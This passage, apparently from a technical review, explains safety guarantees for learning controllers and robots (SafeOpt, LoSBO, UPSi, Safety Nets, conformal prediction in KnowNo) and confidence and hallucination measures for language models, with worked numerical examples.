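Mathematicians measure this irregularity with the function's norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, which is a set of functions built from the kernel. A function that is a sum of kernel-shaped bumps, with heights α₁, α₂ and so on at the points x₁, x₂ and so on, has the norm

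‖f‖ = √(Σ αᵢ αⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ))

where the sum runs over all pairs of bumps. The norm is large for functions that change a lot over short distances. With the kernel above, a function that falls from 1 to 0 over a distance of ℓ has a norm of at least 1.3. If it falls that far within a tenth of ℓ, its norm is at least 10.

B is often the largest part of β. In the main simulations by Fiedler and colleagues, B was 10 and the rest of the formula could add at most about 1 over 20 trials. If the true norm may be 10, a safe setting with an exactly measured performance of 1.0 shows only that settings within 0.10ℓ of it are safe. With β = 2 the limit was 0.47ℓ, so SafeOpt would treat settings between these two distances as safe although their performance could be below the threshold.

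### A factor of 2

Fiedler and colleagues report that, as far as they know, every earlier implementation of SafeOpt and its variants replaced the proven factor with a heuristic. The proven factor can be so cautious that the search never leaves its starting point. Several implementations used a constant of 2, 3 or 4 instead, which voids SafeOpt's guarantee. Berkenkamp and colleagues, who used 2, wrote that a constant roughly limits the probability of failure in each trial, not over the whole search.

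To test whether this matters in practice, Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10. For each function, they drew 10,000 sets of 100 noisy measurements and calculated the bounds with β = 2. The true function fell outside the bounds at one or more points in an average of 27% of the sets, though the rate varied widely between functions.

A bound that fails only at settings the search never tries does no harm, so they also ran SafeOpt itself. They set the safety threshold a little below each function's average, started each search from a random safe setting, and ran 10,000 searches on each of the 100 functions. SafeOpt tried at least one unsafe setting in 3.95% of the searches with β = 2. On the worst function, it did so in 2,862 of the 10,000 searches.

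The table compares this with the proven factor at different values of B, and with LoSBO, the researchers' alternative. The last column gives the performance of the setting the search selected as best, on a scale from 0% at the safety threshold to 100% at the function's maximum.

| Method | Unsafe searches, average | Unsafe searches, worst function | Searches that never started | Final performance |
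|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, B = 2.5 | 0.859% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, B = 10 (true norm) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, B = 20 | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0% | 0% | 0.018% | 90.90% |

SafeOpt's safety guarantee held when B was set to the true norm. When B was a quarter of the true norm, the average failure rate was still below the guaranteed 1%, but the guarantee is supposed to hold for each function, and the rate on the worst one was over 13%. An engineer tuning one robot can't know in advance whether its function is one with a high failure rate. Setting B high to be safe can prevent the search from starting, which happened in more than two-thirds of searches when B was twice the true norm.

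A poorly chosen kernel can also cause unsafe trials. Fiedler and colleagues saw this when they set the kernel's length scale to four times its true value, even with the correct norm. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) warns that safety depends heavily on such choices.

These were simulations with artificial functions, and SafeOpt with a constant factor has worked well on several real robots. Fiedler and colleagues conclude that this version makes a search cautious but does not ensure safety. Caution may be enough if a crash only wastes a trial. But when the robot must not crash, the engineer can't find the right constant by trial and error, because a wrong constant could cause the crash that SafeOpt is supposed to prevent.

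### LoSBO: a limit on slope and noise

A valid B would solve the problem, but Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, argue that engineers cannot at present derive one from what they know about a machine. Their alternative, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO), needs two numbers with a plainer meaning: the largest possible measurement error E, and the steepest possible slope L of the performance function. If a trial at x gives a measured value y, another setting x′ is safe when

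y − E − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h

Suppose the threshold is 0, the measured performance at x is 1.0, the noise is at most 0.1 and the slope is at most 2. The true performance at x is then at least 0.9, and it can fall by at most 2 for each unit of distance. If the limits on noise and slope are correct, all settings within 0.9 / 2 = 0.45 of x are safe with certainty, not just with high probability.

The Gaussian process still determines which safe setting to try next, but it no longer affects which settings count as safe. A poor choice of kernel or β can slow the search but not make it unsafe. An engineer can therefore adjust β freely, which explains how LoSBO performed so well in the table with β = 2.

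The calculation fails if the true slope can reach 3. Performance could then fall from 0.9 to the threshold within a distance of 0.3, so the settings between 0.3 and 0.45 may be unsafe although LoSBO allows them. At 0.45, performance could be as low as −0.45. A smaller first step might reveal the mistake. At a distance of 0.2, the true performance could be 0.3. If the slope were at most 2 and the noise at most 0.1, no measurement there could be below 0.4, so a reading of 0.3 would show that one of these limits is wrong. But LoSBO keeps SafeOpt's rule for choosing trials, which favors the edge of the safe set, so its first step may well be to 0.45.

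LoSBO's perfect record in the simulations is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Fiedler and colleagues calculated each function's steepest slope from the function itself and added 10%, and the proof already rules out unsafe trials when the slope is correct. The simulations do show that LoSBO also finds good settings, which no proof guarantees, but they don't show that an engineer can find the correct slope for a real machine.

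Researchers disagree about how hard that is. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe suggest deriving the slope from physics or a detailed simulation. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, reply that the slope is usually unknown too, and about as difficult to estimate as the norm. They also point out that performance can change most abruptly where a machine becomes unstable. For example, if a controller setting *a* multiplies the robot's distance from its balance point at every time step, then over 1,000 steps the distance shrinks to less than a ten-thousandth of its original size with *a* = 0.99, but grows about 21,000-fold with *a* = 1.01. A slope limit that covers both settings would have to be so large that the search could take only tiny steps.

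*Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (2025) extends LoSBO to several safety constraints and uses it to tune the steering controller of a real autonomous car. Another successor drops the grid of settings, because a grid becomes impractical with more than about three numbers to tune.

### Estimating the norm from data

Estimating B from the trials is dangerous because the estimate tends to be too low. Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026) explain in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* that a finite number of measurements generally gives only a lower limit on the norm. For example, after one exact measurement of 1.0, the smoothest function that fits has a norm of 1, even if the true function's norm is 10.

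Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues estimate B by simulation. After each trial, their program generates 1,000 random functions that fit the measurements so far and calculates the norm of each. It discards some of the largest norms, nearly 80 at most, and uses the largest remaining one as B. It also estimates separate norms for small regions around the tried settings, so that sharp changes in the function far from those settings don't slow the search.

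In tests on 200 artificial functions, only two of the estimates came out too low. On a real pendulum that the controller had to keep upright, the method improved the controller considerably in 30 trials, all of them safe. In simulated robot tasks, SafeOpt often failed when given a low guess for the norm, for instance by crashing a lunar lander, and mostly explored too little when given a high one.

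With the settings they used, however, their guarantee is only that the search will be safe with a probability of about 89%, at 99% confidence. It also assumes that the true function's norm comes from the same distribution as the norms of the simulated functions. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has access to the distribution that real functions come from. They built the 200 test functions from the same kind of bumps, so the test gives little evidence about a machine that behaves differently. An earlier version, Tokmak, Schön and Baumann's *PACSBO* (2024), assumed instead that the simulated functions have at least the true norm on average, which is no easier to check.

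Wenzel and colleagues estimate the true norm by extrapolating from how quickly the lower limit levels off as measurements become denser. This method has a firmer mathematical basis, but it needs noise-free measurements at points that are all safe to try, so it suits a function an engineer can calculate on a computer rather than a robot that might crash.

Other recent work removes different assumptions. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) derives limits for many kinds of noise but still assumes the norm is known. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues, 2026) requires neither a norm nor a slope. Its program simulates many functions that fit the data, then uses the lowest and highest simulated values at each setting as the bounds. This method can allow for sudden jumps in performance,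 and it tuned a real pendulum without an unsafe trial. But the guarantee again requires the true function to resemble the simulated ones, so an assumption about the distribution of functions replaces B.

### UPSi: a filter for every action

SafeOpt tunes a few numbers and evaluates each setting over a whole trial. Robots that use reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards) may adjust thousands of weights in a neural network and need a check on every action. A predictive safety filter simulates where each action could lead. If the action might break a safety constraint, the filter replaces it with the closest action that would not.

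Such a filter needs a model of how the robot moves. Gaussian processes become slow with large amounts of data, so Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, use an ensemble of neural networks. Each network predicts the robot's next state and the size of the random noise around it. Their filter, UPSi, measures certainty with the ratio

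noise variance / (noise variance + variance between the networks' predictions)

If the noise variance is 0.04, the ratio is 0.8 when the variance between the networks' predictions is 0.01, and 0.1 when it is 0.36. The designer sets a minimum ratio, and UPSi stays within the region where the ratio is at least that high.

To check an action, UPSi plans several steps ahead and surrounds the predicted path with a tube wide enough to contain the accumulated noise. The whole tube must satisfy the safety constraints and stay where the model's uncertainty is low, and it must end in a region where the robot can remain safe indefinitely. Earlier filters of this kind ignored disagreement among the networks, so a plan could pass the check by going where the model was wrong. UPSi was substantially safer than these filters on standard simulated tasks, though the tests used a simplified version of the method.

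The proof for the full method rests on five assumptions:

- A safe controller already exists, and its data make the model certain in the starting region.
- The networks never underestimate the noise where the model counts as certain.
- Their predictions there have negligible bias.
- More data only improve the noise estimates and enlarge the certain region.
- The robot's motion, the noise and the certainty ratio change only gradually, with limits on how fast.

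Frauenknecht and colleagues argue that the third assumption usually holds if the networks are large enough. But networks trained on the same data can make the same error, as ensembles of image classifiers do. If they all make the same wrong prediction, the ratio is close to 1 and UPSi treats the region as certain. The fifth assumption has the same difficulty as LoSBO, because the width of the tube depends on limits that somebody has to supply.

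### A list of the network's mistakes

Designers can do without an uncertainty estimate when they can list every input and know the right answer to each. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to aircraft collision avoidance. ACAS X, the successor to the collision-warning system on today's airliners, looks up its advice to pilots in a huge table of possible encounters. Even a heavily reduced table for horizontal turns takes more than 2 gigabytes, while a recent flight computer has 512 megabytes of memory. A neural network can compress the table, but a wrong answer could turn an aircraft towards the one it should avoid.

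A Safety Net therefore combines the network with a small lookup table that corrects its mistakes. The developers run the network on every input in the original table. Wherever the network is wrong, they store the input and the correct answer in the lookup table. In flight, the software checks the lookup table first and uses the network only if the input isn't there. A less accurate network is just as safe but needs a larger lookup table. If the original table has a million entries and the network gets 97% of them right, the lookup table needs 30,000 entries.

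In the best designs, the networks were right on at least 97% of the data. The combined system was almost 1,000 times smaller than the original table for horizontal advice and more than 10 times smaller for vertical advice. It reproduced the original table without error. This is a stronger result than SafeOpt's or UPSi's because it doesn't depend on assumptions about how the network behaves on unchecked inputs.

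The guarantee covers only the listed inputs, but real aircraft also fly at distances and angles between them. Rounding each measurement to the nearest listed input always gives the table's answer, but for a slightly different encounter. Passing the exact measurement to the network gives a result that nobody has checked. An earlier Safety Net closed this gap by using formal verification to check 304,000 ranges of inputs, each as a whole, but only for one time to closest approach and one pair of aircraft speeds. Both versions guarantee agreement with the original table, so any bad advice in that table remains.

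Christensen and colleagues worked with simplified, open-source versions of the system. The full system has up to 10,000 times as many possible inputs, but still far fewer than the number of images a camera can record. A black-and-white image of only 8 by 8 pixels has about 18 quintillion possible versions, so no developer could check an image classifier this way.

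## Robots that ask for help: conformal prediction

A household robot that takes instructions in ordinary language can receive more inputs than anyone could list, and many of them are ambiguous. If someone says "place the bowl in the microwave" and the counter holds a plastic bowl and a metal one, the robot can guess or ask. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes KnowNo, a system that decides whether to guess or ask. Its rule comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that Vladimir Vovk and others developed in the 1990s. The method turns a model's confidence scores, even inaccurate ones, into sets of answers that contain the right answer with a chosen frequency.

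### Which bowl?

KnowNo first gives a language model the instruction and a list of the objects in view, and the model writes four possible next steps. KnowNo adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and labels the five options A to E. It then prompts the model to answer with the letter of the correct option, and uses the probability of each letter as the model's confidence in that option.

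Scoring each option by a single letter, rather than by its whole sentence, avoids penalizing long options. A sentence's probability is the product of the probabilities of its words, so a long sentence gets a low probability however sensible it is. In a simulated task whose options varied widely in length, KnowNo asked for help 79% of the time when it used letters, while a version that used sentence probabilities asked every time.

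In Ren and colleagues' example with the two bowls, the model assigns 44% to microwaving the plastic bowl, 41% to microwaving the metal one, and 8% and 3% to two options that each involve throwing a bowl away. KnowNo keeps the options that reach a threshold, here 21%. Two remain, so the robot asks which bowl the person means. If only one had remained, the robot would have acted without asking.

### How to set the threshold

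The threshold comes from a calibration set, which consists of past cases that have known answers and were not used to train the model. The designer gives each case a score that is higher when the model did worse. KnowNo's score is 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the correct option, so a case where that probability was 70% scores 0.3.

With n calibration cases and an accepted error rate α, the threshold q is the k-th smallest score, where

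k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

For 99 cases and an error rate of 10%, k is 90. The prediction set for a new case contains every option whose score is at most q. If the 90th smallest score is 0.79, the set contains every option with a probability of at least 21%. This version of the method is called split conformal prediction because it keeps the calibration cases separate from the training data.

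The proof that it works assumes that the 99 calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 cases is equally likely. Independent draws from the same source always meet this condition. If no two scores are equal, the score of the new case's correct option is equally likely to take any rank from 1st to 100th. The prediction set contains the correct option whenever that score is at most q. This happens when the score is among the 90 lowest of the 100 scores, which has a 90% chance.

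For other numbers of cases, rounding k up makes the coverage slightly higher. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) gives the general limits without ties as 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), or 90% and 91% for 99 cases.

These figures are averages over all the calibration sets the designer might have collected. With a single set of 99 cases, the coverage in later use has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points around 90%. With 1,000 cases, it typically lies between 88% and 92%. Ren and colleagues used 400 cases and wanted 99% confidence that the error rate would stay within their target. By their formula, they must calibrate for an error rate of about 11% to meet a target of 15%, which leaves a safety margin against an unlucky calibration set.

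The proof doesn't assume that the model is good. If the scores are random noise, the sets still have the guaranteed coverage, but they are too large to be useful. Ren and colleagues saw a milder case of this when they replaced Google's PaLM 2 with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the letters D and E. KnowNo still planned correctly in 87% of cases, above its target of 85%, but it asked for help in 86% of cases, up from 67% with PaLM 2.

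### What the robots did

Coverage becomes a success rate because a person answers the robot's questions. If the set contains the correct option, the robot carries it out when it is the only one, and otherwise the person picks it. If the set lacks the correct option, the robot may do the wrong thing, or the person may see that none of the options is right and stop the robot. The robot therefore fails at most as often as the set lacks the correct option, provided that people always answer correctly. If the robot asked in two-thirds of cases, a person who answered one question in twenty wrongly would add about 3 percentage points of failures.

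Ren and colleagues first simulated a robot arm that moved blocks and bowls, with 200 trials for each method and each kind of ambiguity. With a target of 85%, KnowNo asked for help in 18% of cases when the instruction used an unusual word such as "receptacle" for a bowl, 69% when it left the direction open ("next to the green bowl"), and 79% when it left the number open ("a few blocks"). A better language model could reduce the first figure, but no model can determine which side of the bowl someone prefers if neither the instruction nor the scene reveals it.

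The researchers compared KnowNo with several alternatives. Simple Set adds options from the most to the least probable until their probabilities sum to the target, which would work if the probabilities were calibrated. Ensemble Set does the same with the frequency of each answer over 20 differently worded prompts. Two other methods prompted the model directly, one for the possible options and the other for whether it was certain. KnowNo came closest to the 85% target overall, and at some success rates it needed up to 24% less help than Simple Set. Ensemble Set did well at moderate success rates but took 20 times the computation. In some cases, none of its 20 prompts produced the correct answer, so no threshold could have included it in the set.

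They then tested real robots on two tasks. In one, an arm sorted toy food by a person's tastes, only some of which the model had been given, with a target of 75%. In the other, a mobile robot fetched, stored and threw away objects in an office kitchen, with a target of 85%.

| Task | Method | Correct plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
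| Sorting food | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| Sorting food | Never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen | Never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |

The planning rates are equal because the researchers adjusted Simple Set in simulation until it planned correctly as often as KnowNo, so that only the amount of help would differ. Asking for help clearly improved success, nearly doubling it in the sorting task. KnowNo's advantage over Simple Set is smaller. It asks fewer questions, and the designer can set its threshold in advance, without trial and error.

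The robots were still far from independent. In the sorting task, KnowNo asked at least one question in 92% of trials. Many of the instructions were deliberately ambiguous, so a robot in an ordinary home might ask less often.

In the kitchen, the robot planned correctly in 87% of cases but completed only 76% of tasks, because it sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan. The guarantee covers the choice of step. It assumes that the list of objects is right and that the arm can do what the plan requires.

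### Tasks with several steps

Sorting three toys takes several decisions, and the chance of at least one error grows with each decision. If a robot makes each of five independent decisions correctly 95% of the time, it gets all five right only 77% of the time. The steps are also not exchangeable, because what the robot sees at the third step depends on what it did in the first two.

KnowNo therefore treats a whole task as one case. Each calibration case is a complete sequence of correct steps, and its score is 1 minus the lowest probability the model gave any of those steps. The resulting threshold applies at every step. If the prediction set contains the correct step each time, the robot can stay on the correct path by asking for help when needed, so it only encounters the kinds of situations in the calibration sequences. Whole tasks can be exchangeable even though their steps are not, and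 when they are, the original proof applies to them.

### What an average can hide

Suppose nine-tenths of a robot's instructions are easy and one-tenth are hard. If its prediction sets contain the correct option in 99% of the easy cases and 9% of the hard ones, the average is 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 9% = 90%. The 90% guarantee holds, even though the sets omit the correct option in 91% of the hard cases.

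High average coverage can hide failures on a rare class. If six in every thousand women screened have breast cancer, a program that put only "healthy" in every woman's set would have 99.4% coverage but miss every cancer. Setting a separate threshold for each class, using only calibration cases of that class, makes coverage hold within each class. The same method works for groups that the software can recognise, such as age groups or kinds of instruction.

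To guarantee an error rate of α with separate thresholds, a designer needs at least 1/α − 1 calibration cases in each group. With fewer, k exceeds the number of scores, and the set has to include every possible answer. Limiting missed cancers to 1% therefore takes at least 99 examinations with cancer, which means screening about 16,500 women. An error rate of one in a million would take 999,999 cases, so conformal prediction is a poor fit for the rarest and worst failures.

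### Why coverage for each individual is out of reach

A patient would rather have a guarantee that holds for people exactly like them than one that holds on average across patients. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, proved that no useful method can provide this without assumptions about the data. The theorem concerns inputs that have no chance of recurring exactly, such as continuous measurements. For a numerical prediction, a method with 90% coverage at each individual input must give an infinitely long range at least 90% of the time. For a choice among options, it must include each option, right or wrong, at least 90% of the time, so with five options the average set would contain at least 4.5.

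Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*, prove why guaranteeing 90% coverage at every exact input requires very large sets. Their proof compares our world with an imagined one that differs only at a single input x, where every answer is equally likely. Since x almost certainly never appears in the calibration data, those data look the same in both worlds, and the method produces the same sets. In the imagined world, 90% coverage at x requires a set that contains, on average, 90% of all possible answers. The method must therefore give an equally large set in our world, even if the answer at x is obvious.

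One weaker goal is 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of patients. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) point out that a crude way to achieve this is to use 99.5% coverage overall. Even if all the misses, 0.5% of patients, fell in one group containing a tenth of patients, they would be only 5% of that group. The paper also proves that no method free of assumptions about the data can give essentially narrower ranges than this kind of solution. If prediction errors are Gaussian, the ranges become 43% wider, which may be tolerable. With heavier tails or smaller groups, they widen much more.

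Designers can respond to these theorems in two ways. They can require coverage only for groups, either by naming the groups that matter in advance, as with separate thresholds, or by using the method Barber and colleagues constructed for groups of similar patients. Or they can make assumptions about the data. For example, the textbook prediction interval for linear regression has the right coverage at every individual input if the relationship is linear and the errors are Gaussian with constant variance. Tibshirani and colleagues also show that any method whose average coverage holds for all exchangeable data is a form of conformal prediction, so a new method without further assumptions would not avoid the problem.

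### When the data change

The proof also fails if new cases differ systematically from the calibration set. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a model that predicts diseases from MRI scans, calibrated on equal numbers of infants and adults, although only 5% of the hospital's patients are infants. Suppose the prediction sets cover 98% of infants and 82% of adults. Average coverage is then 90% in the calibration set but only 82.8% in the hospital.

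Weighting can correct this. Each calibration case gets a weight equal to how common its kind is in use, divided by how common it is in the calibration set. Here an infant gets a weight of 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1 and an adult 0.95 / 0.5 = 1.9. The threshold is then roughly the score below which 90% of the total weight lies, with a small allowance for the new case. This restores 90% coverage if the designer knows the weights and only the mix of inputs has changed, not the relation between a scan and the disease. The calibration set must also include every kind of case that appears in use, because no weight can make up for having no infants at all. Uneven weights also reduce the information in the data, so 1,000 cases with these weights are about as informative as 550 equally weighted ones.

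When conditions drift gradually, the designer can give more weight to recent cases. The guaranteed coverage is then

1 − α − 2 Σ w̃ᵢεᵢ

where w̃ᵢ is the share of the weight on case i and εᵢ, between 0 and 1, measures how far the conditions behind case i differ from today's. If every εᵢ is 0.02, a 90% guarantee becomes about 86%. If every εᵢ is 0.3, only about 30% remains. The designer never knows these distances exactly, so the formula explains why small changes do little damage but cannot certify a particular robot in a particular house.

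Adaptive updating, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021, needs no assumption about how the data change. In a simple version, the software raises the threshold q by 0.09 whenever the set misses the correct answer and lowers it by 0.01 whenever the set contains it. These changes cancel only if one case in ten is a miss. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so q cannot move far outside that range. If q rises above 1, the set contains every answer and cannot miss, so q falls again, and if q drops below 0, the set is empty and must miss, so q rises. Over any 1,000 cases, the number of misses will therefore be between 89 and 111.

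However, the software must receive the correct answer after each case. A weather forecaster has it by the next day. KnowNo receives it when a person answers a question, but when the robot acts alone, the software receives a correction only if someone notices the mistake and reports it. The guarantee is also an average over time. If the robot moves to an unfamiliar kitchen, the threshold rises only after the robot has started making mistakes there.

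### Does the guarantee fail where people need it?

Rudner and Toner object that conformal prediction relies on new data resembling the old, and that designers often cannot tell when this is no longer true. They add that the standard assumptions would be violated in all of their examples of applications where models tend to fail. On this view, the guarantee is mathematically sound but does not cover the situations that worry people most.

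Part of this objection has a good reply. Neural networks can be badly overconfident even on familiar data, and conformal prediction corrects for that without any assumption about the network, as the trial with GPT-3.5 showed. Weighting handles changes that the designer can describe, and adaptive updating handles other changes when feedback is quick and a single mistake does little harm. Recalibrating is often quick. Ren and colleagues labelled 400 single-step cases in about an hour and a half, so an owner could plausibly calibrate a robot for a new home in an afternoon.

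None of this helps when a robot first encounters something dangerous and unfamiliar. If a model is 95% confident that a sealed metal tin is a plastic food box, KnowNo will put only "heat the box" in the set, and the robot will not ask for help. A designer can use a conformal method to flag unfamiliar inputs, but the method guarantees only that the software will rarely flag familiar ones. It does not limit how many unfamiliar inputs the software misses. Rudner and Toner are therefore right about the hazards that matter most for safety. A designer should use conformal prediction to decide how often a robot asks for help in ordinary conditions, and add other protection against surprises.

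### Making some mistakes count more

KnowNo's error rate counts a drink in the wrong drawer the same as a metal bowl in the microwave. Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos and Bates also describe, limits the average of a loss instead of the frequency of errors. The designer chooses a setting λ that makes the output more cautious as it grows, and takes the smallest λ for which the average loss on the n calibration cases is at most

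α − (B − α)/n

where α is now the accepted average loss and B is the largest possible loss. In one example, a program marks the pixels of an image that show a tumour, and the loss is the fraction of tumour pixels it misses. With α = 0.1, B = 1 and 1,000 cases, the designer picks the λ at which the program misses 9.91% of tumour pixels on average, and the expected loss on a new image is then at most 10%.

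The method assumes exchangeable cases, a loss with a known maximum, and a loss that never rises as λ grows. It needs more calibration cases when the maximum loss is large. Suppose leaving the correct option out of the set costs 100 when the alternative could start a fire and 1 otherwise, and the highest acceptable average loss is 0.5. With 1,000 cases, the average loss in calibration must be at most 0.4. With 100 cases, the limit is negative, so no setting qualifies even if the robot made no mistakes in calibration.

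A designer can also leave the sets as they are and choose actions more carefully. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) prove that prediction sets are the right form of uncertainty estimate for decision-makers who want the best result they can count on with a chosen probability, such as 90%. They also prove that the best rule for such decision-makers is to pick the action whose worst result within the set is least bad.

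Suppose a robot is unsure whether a bowl is plastic or metal. Heating food is worth 10 if the bowl is plastic and −1,000 if it is metal, while asking first is worth 8 either way. If the prediction set contains only "plastic", the robot heats the food. If it contains both materials, the worst results are −1,000 for heating and 8 for asking, so the robot asks. Unlike KnowNo, this rule lets the robot act on a set with several answers when the choice between them makes little difference, such as when either of two drawers would work.

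The rule ignores anything outside the set. If the set contains only "plastic" every time but 2% of the bowls are metal, coverage is 98%, above the 90% target. Yet the average result of heating is 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 1,000 = −10.2, much worse than asking. Someone who cares about the average result, or about the worst 2% of cases, would need a far higher coverage target or a separate rule for metal.

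### Robots without a list of options

Many newer robots use a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. KnowNo scores five labelled steps, but such a model has no list of steps to score, and many slightly different movements may be equally correct, so KnowNo's scoring cannot be applied unchanged. One alternative is to sample several possible movements and predict the result of each.

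In *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026) have a robot choose among 8 or 16 candidate movements at a time, some from a vision-language-action model and others from a conventional planner or a library of skills. A second network predicts up to two seconds ahead and estimates how likely each candidate is to make progress, cause a collision or get stuck. These estimates only rank the candidates. A fixed safety check, based on the robot's dimensions, joint limits and stopping distance, rejects any candidate that breaks a constraint, however safe the network rates it. If none passes, the robot tries fallback actions in order: stopping, backing up to its last safe position, planning again with more candidates, and finally calling a person.

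In 600 simulated episodes, the full system's task completion rate was 7 percentage points higher than that of a system with the safety check alone, a difference that chance would produce only about 1.4% of the time. The share of collisions the network failed to predict fell from 21% to 14%. Special training also cut the calibration error of its risk estimates by a factor of 3.5. These estimates have no conformal guarantee, and the network still misses too many collisions to protect people on its own.

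Zhong and colleagues therefore base their safety claim on the fixed check, which works the same way however wrong the network is. The check still needs an accurate model of the robot and its surroundings. It cannot account for the longer stopping distance caused by a heavy load that nobody entered into the software, or for an obstacle in a sensor's blind spot.

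## Language models: confidence, guessing and declining to answer

KnowNo gave a language model five lettered options, so it could read the model's confidence from the probability of a single letter. A chatbot answering an open question writes sentences instead, and some of them are hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements. Software that decides whether to show, check or withhold such an answer needs another way to measure confidence.

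### Three places to look

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens it chose gives the probability of the whole answer, which is the first possible measure of confidence. The second is a percentage that the model writes when asked how sure it is. The third is agreement, which is how often the answers match when the model answers the same question several times with some randomness in the choice of tokens.

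These measures can differ because the model generates a stated percentage as text, and nothing forces it to match the token probabilities. Companies also don't always reveal token probabilities, and generating ten answers costs about ten times as much as generating one.

Another problem with token probabilities is that they depend on an answer's wording as well as its content. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of France and has a 40% chance of writing "Paris", 30% of writing "It's Paris" and 30% of writing "France's capital Paris". All three answers name Paris, so the city has a probability of 100%, but no single wording has more than 40%. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", and avoids the problem by having models choose among lettered options.

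### Semantic entropy

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, deal with the wording problem by grouping answers that mean the same thing. Their software samples ten answers to a question and puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, which a language model can judge. If p_k is the share of answers in group k, then

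semantic entropy = −Σ p_k log₂ p_k

This is 0 when all ten answers mean the same thing and 3.3 bits when all ten differ in meaning. The table uses invented counts to compare it with the entropy of the exact wordings for two questions.

| Question | Ten answers | Entropy of wordings | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of France? | "Paris" (4), "It's Paris" (3), "France's capital Paris" (3) | 1.57 bits | 0 bits |
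| What is the target of the drug sotorasib? | "KRAS G12C" (6), "KRAS G12D" (4) | 0.97 bits | 0.97 bits |

The model seems less sure about Paris than about the drug when judged by the wording of its answers. Semantic entropy correctly shows that it is less sure about the drug. The drug's correct target is KRAS G12C, so a system that relied on a single answer would have a 40% chance of giving the wrong target.

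Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets. When a wrong answer and a right one were picked at random, the wrong one had the higher semantic entropy about 79% of the time. Entropy based on token probabilities identified the wrong answer 69% of the time, as did a classifier trained to predict errors from the model's internal state. The classifier did worse on questions unlike its training data, whereas semantic entropy needs no training.

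The grouping step sometimes goes wrong. In one case, the researchers asked when a British broadcaster had launched its digital service, and some answers gave only the year 1998 while others gave 1 October 1998. The software treated these as different answers and reported high uncertainty, although all of them were correct.

A more serious limit is that semantic entropy detects only confabulations, the researchers' term for wrong answers that vary at random from one attempt to the next. A model that has learned a common misconception may give the same wrong answer ten times, which produces a semantic entropy of 0.

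### What training on human feedback changed

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Kadavath and colleagues found that large pretrained models were well calibrated on many kinds of multiple-choice questions, and that calibration improved with size, up to their largest model of 52 billion parameters. Calibration got worse when they replaced one of the options with "none of the above". The models could also estimate fairly well whether their own answers to open-ended questions were correct, especially when the prompt included several other answers they had produced.

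To turn a pretrained model into a chatbot, developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains the model to produce answers people prefer. This encourages the model to put most of its probability on the preferred answer, even if that answer is often wrong. Kadavath and colleagues found that such models looked badly calibrated, but that temperature scaling, the one-number correction used for image classifiers, corrected much of the miscalibration.

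Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, found that asking a chatbot to state its confidence as a percentage often worked better than using its probabilities. The table shows GPT-4's calibration error on trivia questions (TriviaQA), science exam questions (SciQ) and questions designed to elicit common misconceptions (TruthfulQA).

| Source of confidence | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
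|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ten answers that agree | 0.078 | 0.219 | 0.445 |
| Stated percentage, one guess | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.350 |
| Stated percentages, four guesses | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.198 |

Having the model propose four answers and give each a percentage helped most on the two harder sets. Tian and colleagues compare this with the finding that people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives.

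The researchers describe the first row as the model's own probabilities. But many chatbots did not reveal these, so the researchers estimated them from ten sampled answers. For those models, the comparison is between stated confidence and agreement among the samples. Stated confidence was also not always better calibrated. Claude 1, an early Anthropic model, was slightly worse calibrated on SciQ and TruthfulQA when it stated one guess and a percentage. Even GPT-4's best result on the misconceptions was poor, as might be expected if a model has learned a popular error as firmly as a fact.

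### Why models guess

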